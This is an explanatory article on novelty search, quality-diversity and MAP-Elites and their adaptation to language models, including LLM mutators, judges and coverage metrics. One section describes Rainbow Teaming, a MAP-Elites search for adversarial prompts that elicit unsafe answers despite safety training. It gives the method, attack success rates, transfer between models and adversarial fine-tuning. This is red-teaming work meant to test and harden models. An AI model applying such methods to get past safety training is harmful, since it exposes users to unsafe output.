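# Quality-diversity and novelty search for finding a wide range of behaviours in language models

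## What are novelty search and quality-diversity search?

Novelty search and quality-diversity search are two families of search algorithms that return a varied collection of solutions, whereas an ordinary optimiser returns a single best solution. Both come from evolutionary computation, which imitates natural selection by repeatedly keeping some candidates and altering them at random. Novelty search keeps a candidate if it behaves differently from anything found so far. Quality-diversity search looks for the best example of each kind of behaviour. Researchers developed both on simulated robots and have since applied them to language models.

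Suppose a team wants to find the different ways a language model gives false answers to factual questions. The model under study is the target model, and its behaviour is what it does in response to an input, here an answer containing some kind of error. The team writes a few questions, sends them to the target model and has a second model, the judge, score each answer between 0 and 1 for how confidently false it is. That score is the fitness. The team then has a language model slightly rewrite the highest-scoring questions (a mutation), scores the new answers, and repeats. After a few hours the scores are high. But if invented book references happened to score well early on, most of the surviving questions descend from one that drew out an invented reference, and the team has two hundred questions that produce the same mistake. The target model may also get dates and sums wrong, but the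 questions that led to those errors scored a bit lower at the start, so the team dropped them.

Search algorithms had trouble producing variety long before anyone ran them on prompts. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, observe that searches tend to converge early on one or a few good solutions, even when their designers add devices to encourage variety. They give the example of an earlier project that evolved soft-bodied robots in simulation. The project presented a wide range of body shapes, but these came from separate runs, and most of the bodies within any one run looked alike. This evidence is about robots, and how strongly the same problem affects prompt optimisation is a separate empirical question. But the mechanism carries over easily enough. If selection depends on a single score, the descendants of whatever scores well first fill the population.

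The remedy is to keep an archive of the candidates found so far and compare each new one against it. The comparison uses a behaviour descriptor, which is the set of features used to tell behaviours apart. The team could use the kind of error as its descriptor. An answer's signature is the set of values recorded for that answer. The search can then reward difference and detect rediscovery, which is effort spent on a behaviour already in the archive.

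### Why aiming at the goal can fail

Searching with a single score can reduce variety, and it can also keep the search from reaching the goal that the score measures. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive when a reasonable algorithm that follows the fitness function will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their everyday example is the Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart is the obvious way to try to get free, but it doesn't work, and escaping begins with pushing them together. A score that rewarded distance between the fingers would penalise this necessary first step.

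They tested the idea in two-dimensional mazes, where a simulated robot had a fixed time to reach a goal. Six rangefinders measured the distance to nearby walls, four radar sensors gave the rough direction of the goal, and a small neural network turned these readings into steering and speed. They evolved the networks in populations of 250 using NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with tiny networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations. The mazes had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot stuck in one would seem nearly successful if judged only by its remaining distance.

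Lehman and Stanley ran the same algorithm with three different rewards, keeping everything else the same. The first was a conventional fitness, a constant minus the robot's distance from the goal when its time ran out. The second was novelty, which measured how far the robot's final position was from those of other robots, regardless of the goal. As a control, they assigned fitness at random. They counted a robot as a solution if it finished within five units of the goal.

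| Maze | Novelty | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium, mean evaluations to a solution | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard with two walls removed, runs solved | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, the route to the goal first leads through places where fitness is much lower. Selecting for closeness to the goal did no better there than selecting at random. (A later passage of the paper gives fitness four successes instead of three, which does not affect this conclusion.) The fitness version already had a way to preserve variety, because NEAT shields networks of unusual structure from competition. This did not help, presumably because robots with differently structured networks can drive into the same dead end. Novelty search also did better on a simulated two-legged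 robot, though by a smaller margin, with an average walking distance over 50 runs of 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 under fitness.

With the walls removed, novelty search solved the maze in only five of 100 runs, which is not significantly better than the two solutions found by fitness-based search. Robots could keep scoring as novel by travelling across the empty plane in slightly different directions, without learning anything about the maze. This matters for language models because there is no end to the prompts one could write or to the small ways in which two answers can differ. Whether a search over prompts or answers resembles the walled maze or the open one depends largely on the descriptor. A descriptor with six kinds of error gives a closed space, while one based on free wording is much closer to the open plane, because every rephrased answer counts as new.

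The walled maze also favours novelty search because of how behaviour is described. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, point out that final position is a descriptor closely aligned with the goal, so a robot population that keeps reaching new places must eventually reach the exit. Lehman and Stanley's own variations show how much the choice of descriptor matters. When they recorded final positions only to the nearest square of a coarse four-by-four grid, novelty search still solved the hard maze, but it needed about 117,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 35,000 for exact positions. When they used the fitness value itself as the descriptor, so that all robots at the same distance from the goal counted as doing the same thing, it solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. This change did more harm than the coarse grid because it could treat robots on opposite sides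 of the maze as identical, and a useful intermediate position could then look like a dead end that the search had already found. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding from these results that novelty search is the better method.

### The novelty score and the archive

To select for difference, a search needs a number for it. Lehman and Stanley's measure is how sparsely other behaviours surround the new one, taken as the mean distance to the *k* nearest neighbours:

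$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here *x* stands for the candidate, $\mu_i$ for its *i*-th nearest neighbour, and dist for a distance between their signatures that the experimenter chooses. The neighbours come from the current population and the archive together. Take a robot in a straight corridor, with *k* = 2 and earlier robots that stopped at 1, 2 and 3 metres. A newcomer that stops at 2.5 metres has a neighbour half a metre away on each side and scores 0.5. One that stops at 9 metres has its nearest neighbours 6 and 7 metres away and scores 6.5, whether or not 9 metres is anywhere useful. (The maze experiment used squared distances and *k* = 15.)

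If novelty were measured only against the current population, a region would begin to look novel again after the population left it, and the search could go round in circles. The archive prevents some of this by keeping a lasting sample of where the search has been. Formulations differ on whether to compare with the population as well as the archive. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the score against the archive only, while Lehman and Stanley report a replication of their maze work in which comparing with both did better.

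There is also no single rule for which candidates enter the archive. Lehman and Stanley admit a candidate if its novelty, when it first appears, exceeds a threshold $\rho_{min}$. *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) describes a threshold that rises by a fixed percentage when more than a set number of candidates entered over the last few generations, and falls when none did. A simpler rule admits the few most novel candidates of each generation. Another ignores novelty and gives every candidate the same small chance of entry.

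One argument for random admission is that an archive that admits only unusual candidates may discourage further search in regions that have just turned out to be interesting. Gomes and colleagues compared random admission with the most-novel rule and with no archive at all, in six mazes with 30 runs each. Random admission had the highest success rates, and for every value of *k* it spread the search more evenly over the space than the most-novel rule did. The customary *k* = 15 worked well in all three setups. Searching without an archive was acceptable when *k* was small, but measuring novelty against the entire current population with no archive gave the worst results. How fast the archive grew made no significant difference. Lehman and Stanley capped their archive at 250 entries, overwriting the oldest, and all 40 runs still solved the hard maze. All these results come from mazes with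 two-number signatures, so the settings need testing before they are used for text.

One property does carry over, because it follows from the definition: the reward for a given behaviour changes as the archive fills. Liu and colleagues stress this as the main difference from ordinary optimisation, where the target is fixed. An answer with a high novelty score has a low one after ten similar answers have joined the archive, and selection then favours other behaviours.

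### From novelty to local competition

Pure novelty search does not measure how good a candidate is. This mattered little in the maze, where new positions led to the exit anyway, but it matters a lot in the running example. A new kind of error is not necessarily confident or serious, and a search that rewards only difference could fill its archive with trivial errors. Pugh and colleagues note that in most published applications of quality-diversity search, the variety people care about, such as robots with different numbers of legs, likewise does not by itself improve performance.

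One way to fix this is to reward both fitness and novelty, for instance with a weighted sum. This helps when the aim is a single solution. In Gomes and colleagues' mazes, an equal weighting and a method that treats novelty and fitness as two separate objectives both solved the task more often than pure novelty did. But rewarding both works poorly for collecting many kinds of behaviour, because the fitness part of the reward compares all behaviours with each other, regardless of kind. Suppose invented references reach a fitness of 0.95 and arithmetic slips never exceed 0.40. A search that adds global fitness to novelty will concentrate on references, and improving the best arithmetic slip from 0.30 to 0.40 will bring very little reward.

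Lehman and Stanley designed novelty search with local competition to avoid judging very different candidates against each other. As Mouret and Clune retell it, a single contest for speed sets butterflies and bacteria against bears and badgers, so it is a poor way to find the fastest butterfly. The algorithm gives each candidate two scores: its novelty, measured as the distance to its 15 nearest neighbours in descriptor space, and its performance relative to those neighbours. A fast butterfly has a high local score because its neighbours are other butterflies. A multi-objective procedure then selects candidates that do well on either score or strike a good compromise between them. In the algorithm's first demonstration, a single run produced a collection of differently built virtual creatures that could walk.

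Pugh and colleagues treat this as the original quality-diversity algorithm. They formally define the goal as dividing the space of behaviours into niches $N_1, \dots, N_t$ that together cover it, and maximising a quality measure *Q* within every niche. All niches count equally, so the search aims to find the best member of each one, even where the best possible member is mediocre. Older methods that look for several peaks of one fitness function, or for the best trade-offs between two objectives, instead abandon any region that cannot compete overall.

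Even with local competition, all candidates are ranked together by their relative scores, so search effort goes to wherever a candidate is furthest ahead of its neighbours and shifts as those gaps close. Early in a run, there may be so few candidates that a candidate's 15 nearest neighbours are nothing like it. The algorithm also has to maintain both a population and an archive, each with its own settings. Mouret and Clune consider the resulting dynamics hard to predict, and their own algorithm removes most of these mechanisms.

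### MAP-Elites, step by step

MAP-Elites stands for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. "Phenotypic" means that the archive sorts candidates by their resulting traits and behaviour, regardless of their underlying code. The user first picks a fitness function and a small number of descriptor dimensions, then divides each dimension into intervals or categories. This gives a grid of cells, each for behaviours with similar descriptors. Each cell holds at most one candidate, called its elite, which is the highest-scoring one found for that cell so far. For example, if the candidates are robots scored on speed and the dimensions are height and weight, the grid collects the fastest tall heavy robot, the fastest tall light robot, and so on. For the team with the unreliable language model, a single dimension with six kinds of error is enough.

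The algorithm begins by generating a batch of random candidates, evaluating them and putting each in its cell, where only the best survives. It then repeats one loop until the budget runs out:

1. Choose a parent. Pick one of the filled cells at random, each with the same probability, and take its elite.
2. Mutate it. Make an altered copy, or combine it with another elite. For the team, a language model rewrites the stored question.
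3. Evaluate the copy. Send the new question to the target model, let the judge score the answer for fitness, and record the answer's signature.
4. Find the cell that the signature belongs to. It may be the parent's cell or any other.
5. Compare. If the cell is empty, store the newcomer whatever its score. If the cell has an elite, the newcomer replaces it only by scoring higher. Otherwise discard the newcomer.

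The team needs a search because it cannot fill a chosen cell directly. It cannot make the model give a wrong date on demand, and can only change the questions and see which errors result. Mouret and Clune note that if one could visit any cell at will, it would be enough to go through them all in turn.

Step 5 combines elitist selection within each cell, which keeps the candidate with the highest score, and diversity-seeking selection across cells, which keeps candidates that differ from what the archive already holds. A weak candidate that is the first to fill a cell therefore isn't replaced by a much better one in a neighbouring cell. If the fitness score is noisy, a candidate that scored high by luck can hold its cell for a long time, because the comparison doesn't allow for noise. Rainbow Teaming uses this same loop to search for adversarial prompts for language models.

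MAP-Elites needs less bookkeeping than novelty search. It looks up one cell, whereas novelty search has to find nearest neighbours, which takes longer as the collection grows. MAP-Elites also needs no measure of distance between behaviours, which is convenient when the descriptor consists of categories. For example, a wrong date and a misattributed quotation are clearly different errors, but it is hard to say how far apart they are. And since MAP-Elites has only an archive and no separate population, the search cannot move away from a region and lose the solutions it found there.

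Choosing parents from every cell also helps with deception, because a mutation of one cell's elite often lands in another cell. The best way to find a good example of an arithmetic slip may be to start from a question about dates. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in an experiment on small neural networks. Most elites had a parent from the same general region of the map, but the longer lines of descent crossed large parts of it. A search that worked on one cell at a time could not have followed those paths. Mouret and Clune also tried favouring some parents, such as those in cells with empty neighbours, but in preliminary tests this did no better than choosing uniformly.

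In that same experiment, the networks had to recognise patterns on an artificial retina, and the map sorted them by connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites produced a better top network and filled more of the map than a conventional evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling. Random sampling filled the second-largest share of the map, ahead of novelty search with local competition, which was designed to produce diversity. Mouret and Clune could not explain this result. The soft robot results were more mixed. MAP-Elites filled far more of the map than the two conventional algorithms, but its best robot was not significantly faster, and in the cells that each method filled, its robots came less close to the best known performance. The conventional algorithms had concentrated their evaluations in a few cells, while MAP-Elites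 had spread the same number over a 128 by 128 map.

Searching this broadly takes a large number of fitness evaluations, which Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) count as a drawback of the algorithm in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. The 2015 figures are also tentative. Mouret and Clune published them as a preliminary draft, with some of the robot runs unfinished, and asked readers not to draw firm conclusions about performance. Another limitation is that the cells are defined before the search begins, and the search cannot add new kinds. If the target model makes a seventh type of error that nobody thought of, the grid either forces it into one of the six cells or has no place for it.

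### Regions around centroids instead of a grid

Grids become unmanageable as the descriptor gains dimensions. With ten intervals per dimension, two dimensions give 100 cells and six give a million, most of which will stay empty in any run of practical length. When almost every candidate lands in its own cell, candidates rarely compete, and the archive keeps nearly everything the search has tried.

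Vassiliades and Mouret replace the grid with a centroidal Voronoi tessellation. The user chooses the number of cells, say 500, and the program spreads that many points, called centroids, evenly through the descriptor space. It can do this by clustering a large number of random points. Each cell consists of all the signatures closer to its centroid than to any other. The number of cells stays at 500 whether the signature has two numbers or two hundred. The rest of the algorithm does not change. It finds the centroid nearest to a new solution's signature and replaces that cell's elite if the new solution scores higher.

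Centroid cells are harder to interpret than grid cells, which have plain descriptions such as "wrong date, short answer". A centroid cell has only a location, so someone has to read its contents to say what kind of behaviour it holds. Using centroids also again requires a distance measure, to determine which centroid is nearest to each behaviour. Because the centroids are evenly spaced, if real behaviours are concentrated in one small region of the space, a handful of cells there must hold nearly all of them while hundreds of others stay empty.

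### Coverage and QD-score

A search that returns a collection of candidates needs measures that evaluate the whole collection. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) gives the definitions now in use. Coverage is the fraction of cells that hold at least one candidate. The QD-score, which Pugh and colleagues proposed for comparing such algorithms, is the sum of the fitness values of all elites in the archive. The usual third measure is the fitness of the single best candidate, which is all an ordinary optimiser would report.

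The team's six cells are A (invented references), B (wrong dates), C (arithmetic slips), D (misattributed quotations), E (confusing two people) and F (outdated facts). The archive starts with one elite, in A, with a fitness of 0.90. Four new candidates then arrive.

| Candidate | What happens | Elites afterwards | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | A 0.90 | 1/6 | 0.90 |
| A 0.95 | beats 0.90 and replaces it | A 0.95 | 1/6 | 0.95 |
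| A 0.70 | loses to 0.95, discarded | A 0.95 | 1/6 | 0.95 |
| B 0.20 | cell empty, stored | A 0.95, B 0.20 | 2/6 | 1.15 |
| C 0.40 | cell empty, stored | A 0.95, B 0.20, C 0.40 | 3/6 | 1.55 |

If the team had kept a list of the three best candidates overall, it would hold 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70. Those scores are better than the archive's, but all three candidates are invented references. Sorted into the six cells, the list would have a coverage of 1/6 and a QD-score of 0.95. A pure novelty search would have the opposite problem because it ignores scores. It would have added B and C, but not the candidate that raised the score from 0.90 to 0.95. That candidate has the same signature as one already in the archive, so its novelty is zero with *k* = 1.

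Neither measure is enough alone. Coverage ignores quality, so the wrong date at 0.20, which may hardly be an error, counts as much as the invented reference at 0.95. The QD-score includes quality, but a few strong elites can score the same as a larger number of weaker ones. Two elites at 0.80 and 0.75 also add up to 1.55, with a third less coverage. The QD-score also depends on the scale of the fitness function. If fitness can be negative, filling a new cell may lower the total. Scores from different tasks are not directly comparable either, so Bendib and colleagues rescale theirs before averaging over tasks.

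When calculating coverage, Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that can be filled, because some combinations of features may be impossible, just as physics rules out certain robots. If the target model never confuses two people, cell E will stay empty however long the search runs, and the archive in the example has covered 3 of 5 possible cells instead of 3 of 6. With language models, one rarely knows in advance which cells can be filled. An empty cell may mean that the behaviour does not occur or that the search has not found a question that brings it out, and the coverage figure is the same in both cases.

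## How are these searches adapted to language models?

Searches over language models keep the MAP-Elites loop almost unchanged, but roboticists ran it with random numbers and a physics simulator, which are of little use for text.

### What changes when candidates are text

A program can read a simulated robot's height and weight directly, but a paragraph of English has few such measurements beyond its length. The team with the unreliable model therefore has to invent a descriptor, in this case the kind of error, and find a way to tell which kind each new answer contains.

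The target model's outputs are also partly random, so any candidate may score well by luck. The same question may get a wrong date on one try and the right one on the next. The natural remedy is to evaluate each candidate several times. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026), which evolves numerical representations of prompts instead of their wording, points to recent quality-diversity algorithms that handle random outcomes by adapting how they sample.

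Every repeat costs money, however, because evaluating one question takes at least one call to the target model and usually several more to the judge. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) could run 1,024,000 evaluations per run because it used a simulator that needed little compute. Later searches over text tried between two hundred and tens of thousands of candidates.

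Mutation also changes. In robot experiments it usually means adding random noise to numbers, but a language model that rewrites questions tends to make certain kinds of changes. *DEI* (2026) attributes these tendencies to the model's training data, architecture and alignment procedure, and argues that running more copies of the same model only adds random variation around them. If the team's mutator tends to write questions about famous scientists, the archive will fill with whatever errors those questions produce, and the other cells will look harder to fill than they are.

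A language model can take over three jobs in the loop: mutating candidates, scoring them and assigning their descriptors. Researchers handed over mutation first.

### Language models as mutators

Programs that evolve other programs traditionally change the code at random, and even a small random change often completely alters what the code does. Lehman and colleagues instead used a language model trained on edits by human programmers. The model learned to predict each edit from the file and a short message describing the edit. The search algorithm gives this model a stored program and one of three generic messages, such as a request for a small change, and applies the edit that the model returns.

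"Evolution through Large Models" first tested its edit model, a small language model with 300 million parameters, on a short function with up to five planted bugs. The chance that one random mutation would repair every bug fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts repaired all five. The edit model could still fix all five in one step.

In the main experiment, each candidate was a Python program that builds a two-dimensional walking robot out of point masses and springs. Fitness was the distance the robot travelled in simulation, and the descriptor was its height, width and mass, on a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 cells. The language model only edited the programs. Each run started from one of four mediocre hand-written programs, and the search filled most of the map from nearly all of them. Lehman and colleagues then trained the edit model further on edits whose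 programs had been accepted into the map. After this, more of its edits produced code that ran, and the search filled more cells and reached a higher QD-score. In early trials, further rounds of training brought diminishing returns.

Mutation does not need a specially trained model. In *Language Model Crossover*, Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) put several stored candidates one after another into a prompt and let an ordinary language model continue the list. The continuation tends to resemble the examples, so it works like the offspring of several parents. They tested this on the same walking robots, using elites from randomly chosen cells as the examples, and results generally improved with more examples in the prompt. The technique is not specific to code and also works on sentences.

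### One model in all three jobs

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, also used language models to score texts and assign their descriptors. A model writes new texts from prompts that contain stored ones, as in *Language Model Crossover*. To score a text, the program asks a model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is on topic, and computes the fitness from the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. It assigns descriptors in the same way. For example, the probabilities a model gives to "positive" and "negative" place an opinion on a line between the two. Equal steps in those probabilities did not match equal changes in the text, so Bradley and colleagues divided the line into 20 unequal intervals, narrower towards the ends.

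The experiments generated opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based food, sorted by sentiment, and short stories about a spy and a politician. For the stories, one version of the archive sorted by genre, from romance to horror, another by ending, from happy to tragic, and a third by both. Each method ran five times, for 2,000 iterations each time.

The full method had significantly higher QD-scores than all four main baselines on every task. Two baselines sampled repeatedly from a prompt with three hand-written examples, and one of these shuffled the examples each time. The third, a random search, added every output to its pool of examples. The fourth, a quality-only search, kept just the 100 highest-scoring texts. This was the baseline closest to ordinary prompt optimisation, but it did not significantly outperform sampling from a fixed prompt, and it often did worse when stories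 were sorted by genre.

Bradley and colleagues also ran a version of novelty search that used the same descriptors and ignored quality. It tended to beat methods with no diversity goal but did worse than the full method. A cruder filter, which rejected texts that shared too much wording with earlier ones, covered more cells than several baselines but had low QD-scores.

The model that guided the search also produced the scores behind these comparisons, so human ratings are an important check. Six annotators, drawn from the co-authors and their colleagues, rated texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. They also gave each text one of three labels, such as happy ending, tragic ending or neither. The human QD-score adds up the quality ratings over the labels found in a set. (The published values are below 1, so the sum must be a rescaled one.)

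| Method | Human QD-score | Mean quality rating | Human and model labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.772 | 3.90 | 83% |
| Fixed examples | 0.767 | 4.13 | 80% |
| Shuffled examples | 0.696 | 3.50 | 70% |
| Quality-only search | 0.650 | 3.53 | 63% |
| Random search | 0.606 | 3.30 | 73% |

The full method's lead over the fixed prompt is tiny, and annotators preferred the fixed prompt's texts. They saw only fifteen texts per method, five from a single run on each of three tasks. With so few texts and only three labels, the study could hardly have detected whether an archive with 20 intervals held a wider range. Its evidence for the descriptors is stronger. Across the whole study, the model's label matched an annotator's 73% of the time, as often as two annotators agreed with each other. Where the annotators agreed, the model matched them on 82% of texts.

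When Bradley and colleagues started the search without the hand-written examples, the computed QD-score stayed at a comparable level, but the human QD-score fell from 0.772 to 0.383. Increasing the mutator's size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the average human rating of the stories from 3.43 to 4.03 but did not improve the computed QD-score.

In a separate experiment with poetry, GPT-4 did all three jobs. The archive had 25 cells, one for each combination of five verse forms and five tones. GPT-4 rated poems from 1 to 10, so the highest possible QD-score was 250. The search scored 130 after 200 iterations, compared with 99 for repeatedly rewriting one seed poem and 76 for requesting 200 unrelated poems. Some cells stayed empty because, for example, GPT-4's rewrites did not turn poems into limericks.

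Bradley and colleagues could fix this by telling GPT-4 which form and tone to write in. But a method with no archive, which asked for poems in randomly chosen forms and tones, then did about as well on QD-score, though the search still had an advantage with an older version of GPT-4. A search adds little when one can ask for the desired output directly, as with a limerick, but the team can't do that for wrong dates.

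The experimenter also has to choose the axes. A search that varies genre will not explore the difference between first-person and third-person narration unless someone adds that axis. A badly chosen axis can make the texts worse. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many of the stories concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other.

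### Searching for prompts that defeat safety training

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied MAP-Elites to adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to get unsafe answers from a model in spite of its safety training. Their archive stores the prompts, whereas Bradley and colleagues stored what the model wrote. One axis has ten categories of risk and the other has ten kinds of attack, which gives 100 cells. An instruction-tuned Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters serves as both mutator and judge. After filling the archive with some initial prompts, the search repeats five steps:

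1. Choose a parent and a destination. The parent is a random elite. The destination is a descriptor, meaning one risk category and one kind of attack, and the draw favours cells whose elites have low fitness. Fitness here is the probability that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, gives to the response being unsafe.
2. Mutate towards the destination. The mutator rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new kind of attack.
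3. Discard near-copies. If the new prompt shares too many word sequences with its parent, the search drops it before spending any calls on the target model. This removes about 24% of candidates.
4. Send the remaining prompt to the target model and record the response.
5. Compare this response with the one that the destination's elite produced. The judge decides which is more unsafe, over several votes with the order swapped, and the winning prompt keeps the cell.

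The published pseudocode for step 1 weights each cell by $e^{F/t}$, where *F* is the cell's fitness and *t* is 0.1. This would favour cells with high fitness, which contradicts the comment beside it, so the exponent is presumably missing a minus sign. With the minus sign added, the search would choose a cell with a fitness of 0.4 about 150 times as often as one with a fitness of 0.9.

In ordinary MAP-Elites, a candidate's measured behaviour determines its cell. Here the search picks the cell first. Samvelyan and colleagues give several reasons: a classifier might sort prompts wrongly, the mutator might miss whole categories if it isn't given a target cell, and the search can avoid cells that already hold effective prompts. The drawback is that a prompt enters its intended cell even if the mutator didn't follow instructions. Both axes also describe the prompt, so prompts in distant cells may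 draw much the same behaviour from the target model. For example, a question about history and one about medicine can both lead the model to invent a reference.

The reported results are now mostly of historical interest, since the target models date from 2023 and 2024. After 2,000 iterations, the attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, was about 92% for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These percentages cover only the final elites, the best of tens of thousands of candidates, so they measure how much of the grid the search could fill with working prompts rather than how often the models fail in use. On a sample of 100 responses, human annotators labelled 70% as unsafe, GPT-4 66% and Llama Guard 77%.

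An archive built against one model does not reliably show which prompts will work on another. When Samvelyan and colleagues tried the stored prompts on other models, the average success rate was about half that on the original target. The rate varied widely between pairs of models. Prompts found against Mistral almost never worked on Llama 2-chat, while about two-thirds of those found against Llama 2-chat worked on Mistral.

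The Rainbow Teaming paper also compares its search with PAIR, a method that refines prompts for one specified behaviour at a time, on a benchmark of 100 harmful behaviours. With Llama Guard as the classifier, Rainbow Teaming elicited 41 of the behaviours and PAIR, using the same mutator, elicited 11. With the benchmark's own, far stricter classifier, the counts fell to 7 for Rainbow Teaming and 1 for PAIR.

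Samvelyan and colleagues also ran ablations, removing or replacing one part of the search at a time, which help explain why it works. Success rates fell when they generated every candidate from scratch instead of from stored prompts, and also when a mutated prompt had to stay in its parent's cell. The second result agrees with the long lines of descent that Mouret and Clune traced across their map.

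Removing the similarity filter raised the attack success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the archive's self-BLEU, a measure of how much wording its prompts share, from 0.42 to 0.79. Without the filter, the search reused its most effective prompts across many cells, a loss of diversity that the success rate alone would not reveal. Even with the filter, two similar children of the same parent can end up in different cells, because the filter compares a prompt only with its parent.

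Another variant replaced the judge's comparison with Llama Guard's probability when deciding which prompt kept a cell. The resulting archive scored higher when evaluated by Llama Guard but lower when evaluated by GPT-4. Updates to the archive also became rare, because few prompts can beat an elite whose score is close to the maximum of 1, a limit that doesn't apply when two responses are compared directly.

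Samvelyan and colleagues also searched for trivia questions that the target model gets wrong, which is close to the team's own problem. For example, the target model answered "USS Enterprise" when asked for the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*. The archive sorted questions by topic, question word and length. A judge compared the target's answer with that of a larger model, and a question got a fitness of 1 if it was factual and the larger model answered it better. The search filled 97% of the cells with a mean fitness of 0.91, compared with 90% and 0.79 when each question was generated from scratch. A question that didn't meet these conditions could still enter an empty cell with a fitness of 0.1, to serve as a parent later, so the filled cells include questions the target model answered well.

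### Training on what the search finds

Prompts that elicit unsafe responses from a model can also be used to train it to refuse them. Samvelyan and colleagues ran their search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. They paired the prompts from 12 archives with safe refusals, trained the model on them, and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 0.3%. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge and helpfulness fell only slightly.

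Samvelyan and colleagues then ran the search again against the trained model. After 2,000 iterations it reached a success rate of 39%, compared with 0.3% for the 300 test prompts. Those prompts came from the same search against the old model, so they resembled the training examples. The second search could adapt to the new model and found weaknesses that the test set had missed. Its success rate was still much lower than the original 92%, and Samvelyan and colleagues expect that more rounds would help further.

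They acknowledge that the categories are fixed in advance, as in any MAP-Elites grid, and that a 100-cell archive can return at most 100 prompts, however many good ones the search finds. They suggest adding categories or storing several prompts per cell. The method also needs a lot of computation. Each iteration makes two calls to the mutator, one to the target model and four to the judge. A full run takes 14,000 calls, each handling a batch of at least 16 prompts. A typical run took about two days on a large computing cluster.

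### Evolving templates, and showing the archive to the model

Prompts can also be mutated without a language model. *Diverse Prompts* (Santos, Julia and Nascimento, 2025) evolves the structure of ordinary task prompts with a grammar, a set of rules for assembling a prompt from parts. The rules determine whether a prompt includes a role for the model, how many worked examples it has and how many reasoning steps it requests. Each candidate is a list of choices among these rules, and mutation changes some of the choices. A program can compute the descriptor exactly by counting the examples, words and requested steps, so the search needs no judge. However, it can only find prompts that the grammar can build.

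Santos and colleagues ran this on seven reasoning tasks with four models, using 50 questions to measure each prompt's accuracy. They made the models' output deterministic, so accuracy didn't depend on random variation in the answers, but it still depended on which questions were chosen. MAP-Elites filled over 60% of the grid with prompts above 55% accuracy in 21 of the 28 combinations of task and model, while random search did so in 6. But most of the tasks had two possible answers, and guessing on those gets 28 or more out of 50 right about a quarter of the time, so some of these "high performers" may be no better than chance. The difference in coverage between the two methods was statistically significant on only two of the seven tasks.

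For every model, only prompts without worked examples passed the threshold on a logical deduction task with three possible answers. Unlike a single best prompt, an archive can show which kinds of prompt work at all.

In the systems so far, the mutator receives one stored candidate or a handful of them. Lim, Flageat and Cully (2024), in *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity*, give the model a larger sample of the archive, with the fitness and descriptor of each entry. For example, an elite with a fitness of 60 at position (3, 7), made up of the numbers 12, 45 and 8, becomes the line `60:3,7:12,45,8`. After many such lines, the prompt ends with an unfinished one, such as `72:5,2:`, to request a solution about 20% fitter than the best one shown, in a cell that may still be empty. The model continues the pattern, and the program evaluates the numbers it proposes.

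Lim and colleagues tested this on mathematical functions, a robot arm and a six-legged robot, where every candidate is a list of numbers. In most tests it did better than standard MAP-Elites, particularly at finding solutions with high fitness. Text prompts are longer than these lists, so fewer fit into the context, and a model may not be able to extrapolate from their scores in the same way.

| System | What the archive stores | What makes new candidates | What judges quality | What determines the cell |
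|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues | Programs that build robots | Model trained on code edits | Simulator | Measured height, width and mass |
| Bradley and colleagues | Opinions, stories, poems | Model shown stored texts | Language model | Language model's reading of the text |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Adversarial prompts | Model told the destination | Judge comparing two responses | Choice made before mutation |
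| Santos and colleagues | Prompt templates | Random changes within a grammar | Accuracy on 50 questions | Counts taken from the template |
| Lim and colleagues | Lists of numbers | Model shown elites and their scores | Formula or simulator | Formula or simulator |

Archives of this kind are now also used outside quality-diversity research. *MadEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to evolve algorithms for cosmology, describes these archives as a core component of modern systems that guide evolution with language models, such as AlphaEvolve, which evolves entire codebases.

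### Archives that feed back into training

Lehman and colleagues intended their archive as training data from the start, because no language model had seen programs for building these robots. They kept every program that had ever entered the map and performed at least half as well as the best one known for its cell. This gave 280,000 examples, and a stricter threshold of 80% left 95,000. Because each cell had its own threshold, the data included awkwardly shaped robots, which are slow by any general standard but may be the right ones for difficult ground. Models trained on these examples could write new robot programs about as varied and as good as a sample from the data.

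They left out all runs that began from one of the four starting programs. The robots from those runs had scored well, but their movements tended to be chaotic and looked overfitted to flat ground, and including them seemed to harm the later stages of training. These problems had not shown up in either the fitness or the QD-score.

More recent systems build the archive into language model training on problems with checkable answers. *DéjàQ* (2026) evolves the training problems. *EliteReplay* (2026) leaves the problems unchanged and collects different ways of solving them, to try to preserve that variety through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Its archive has a cell for each combination of problem and approach. For a geometry problem, the approaches might be a calculation with coordinates and an argument from symmetry.

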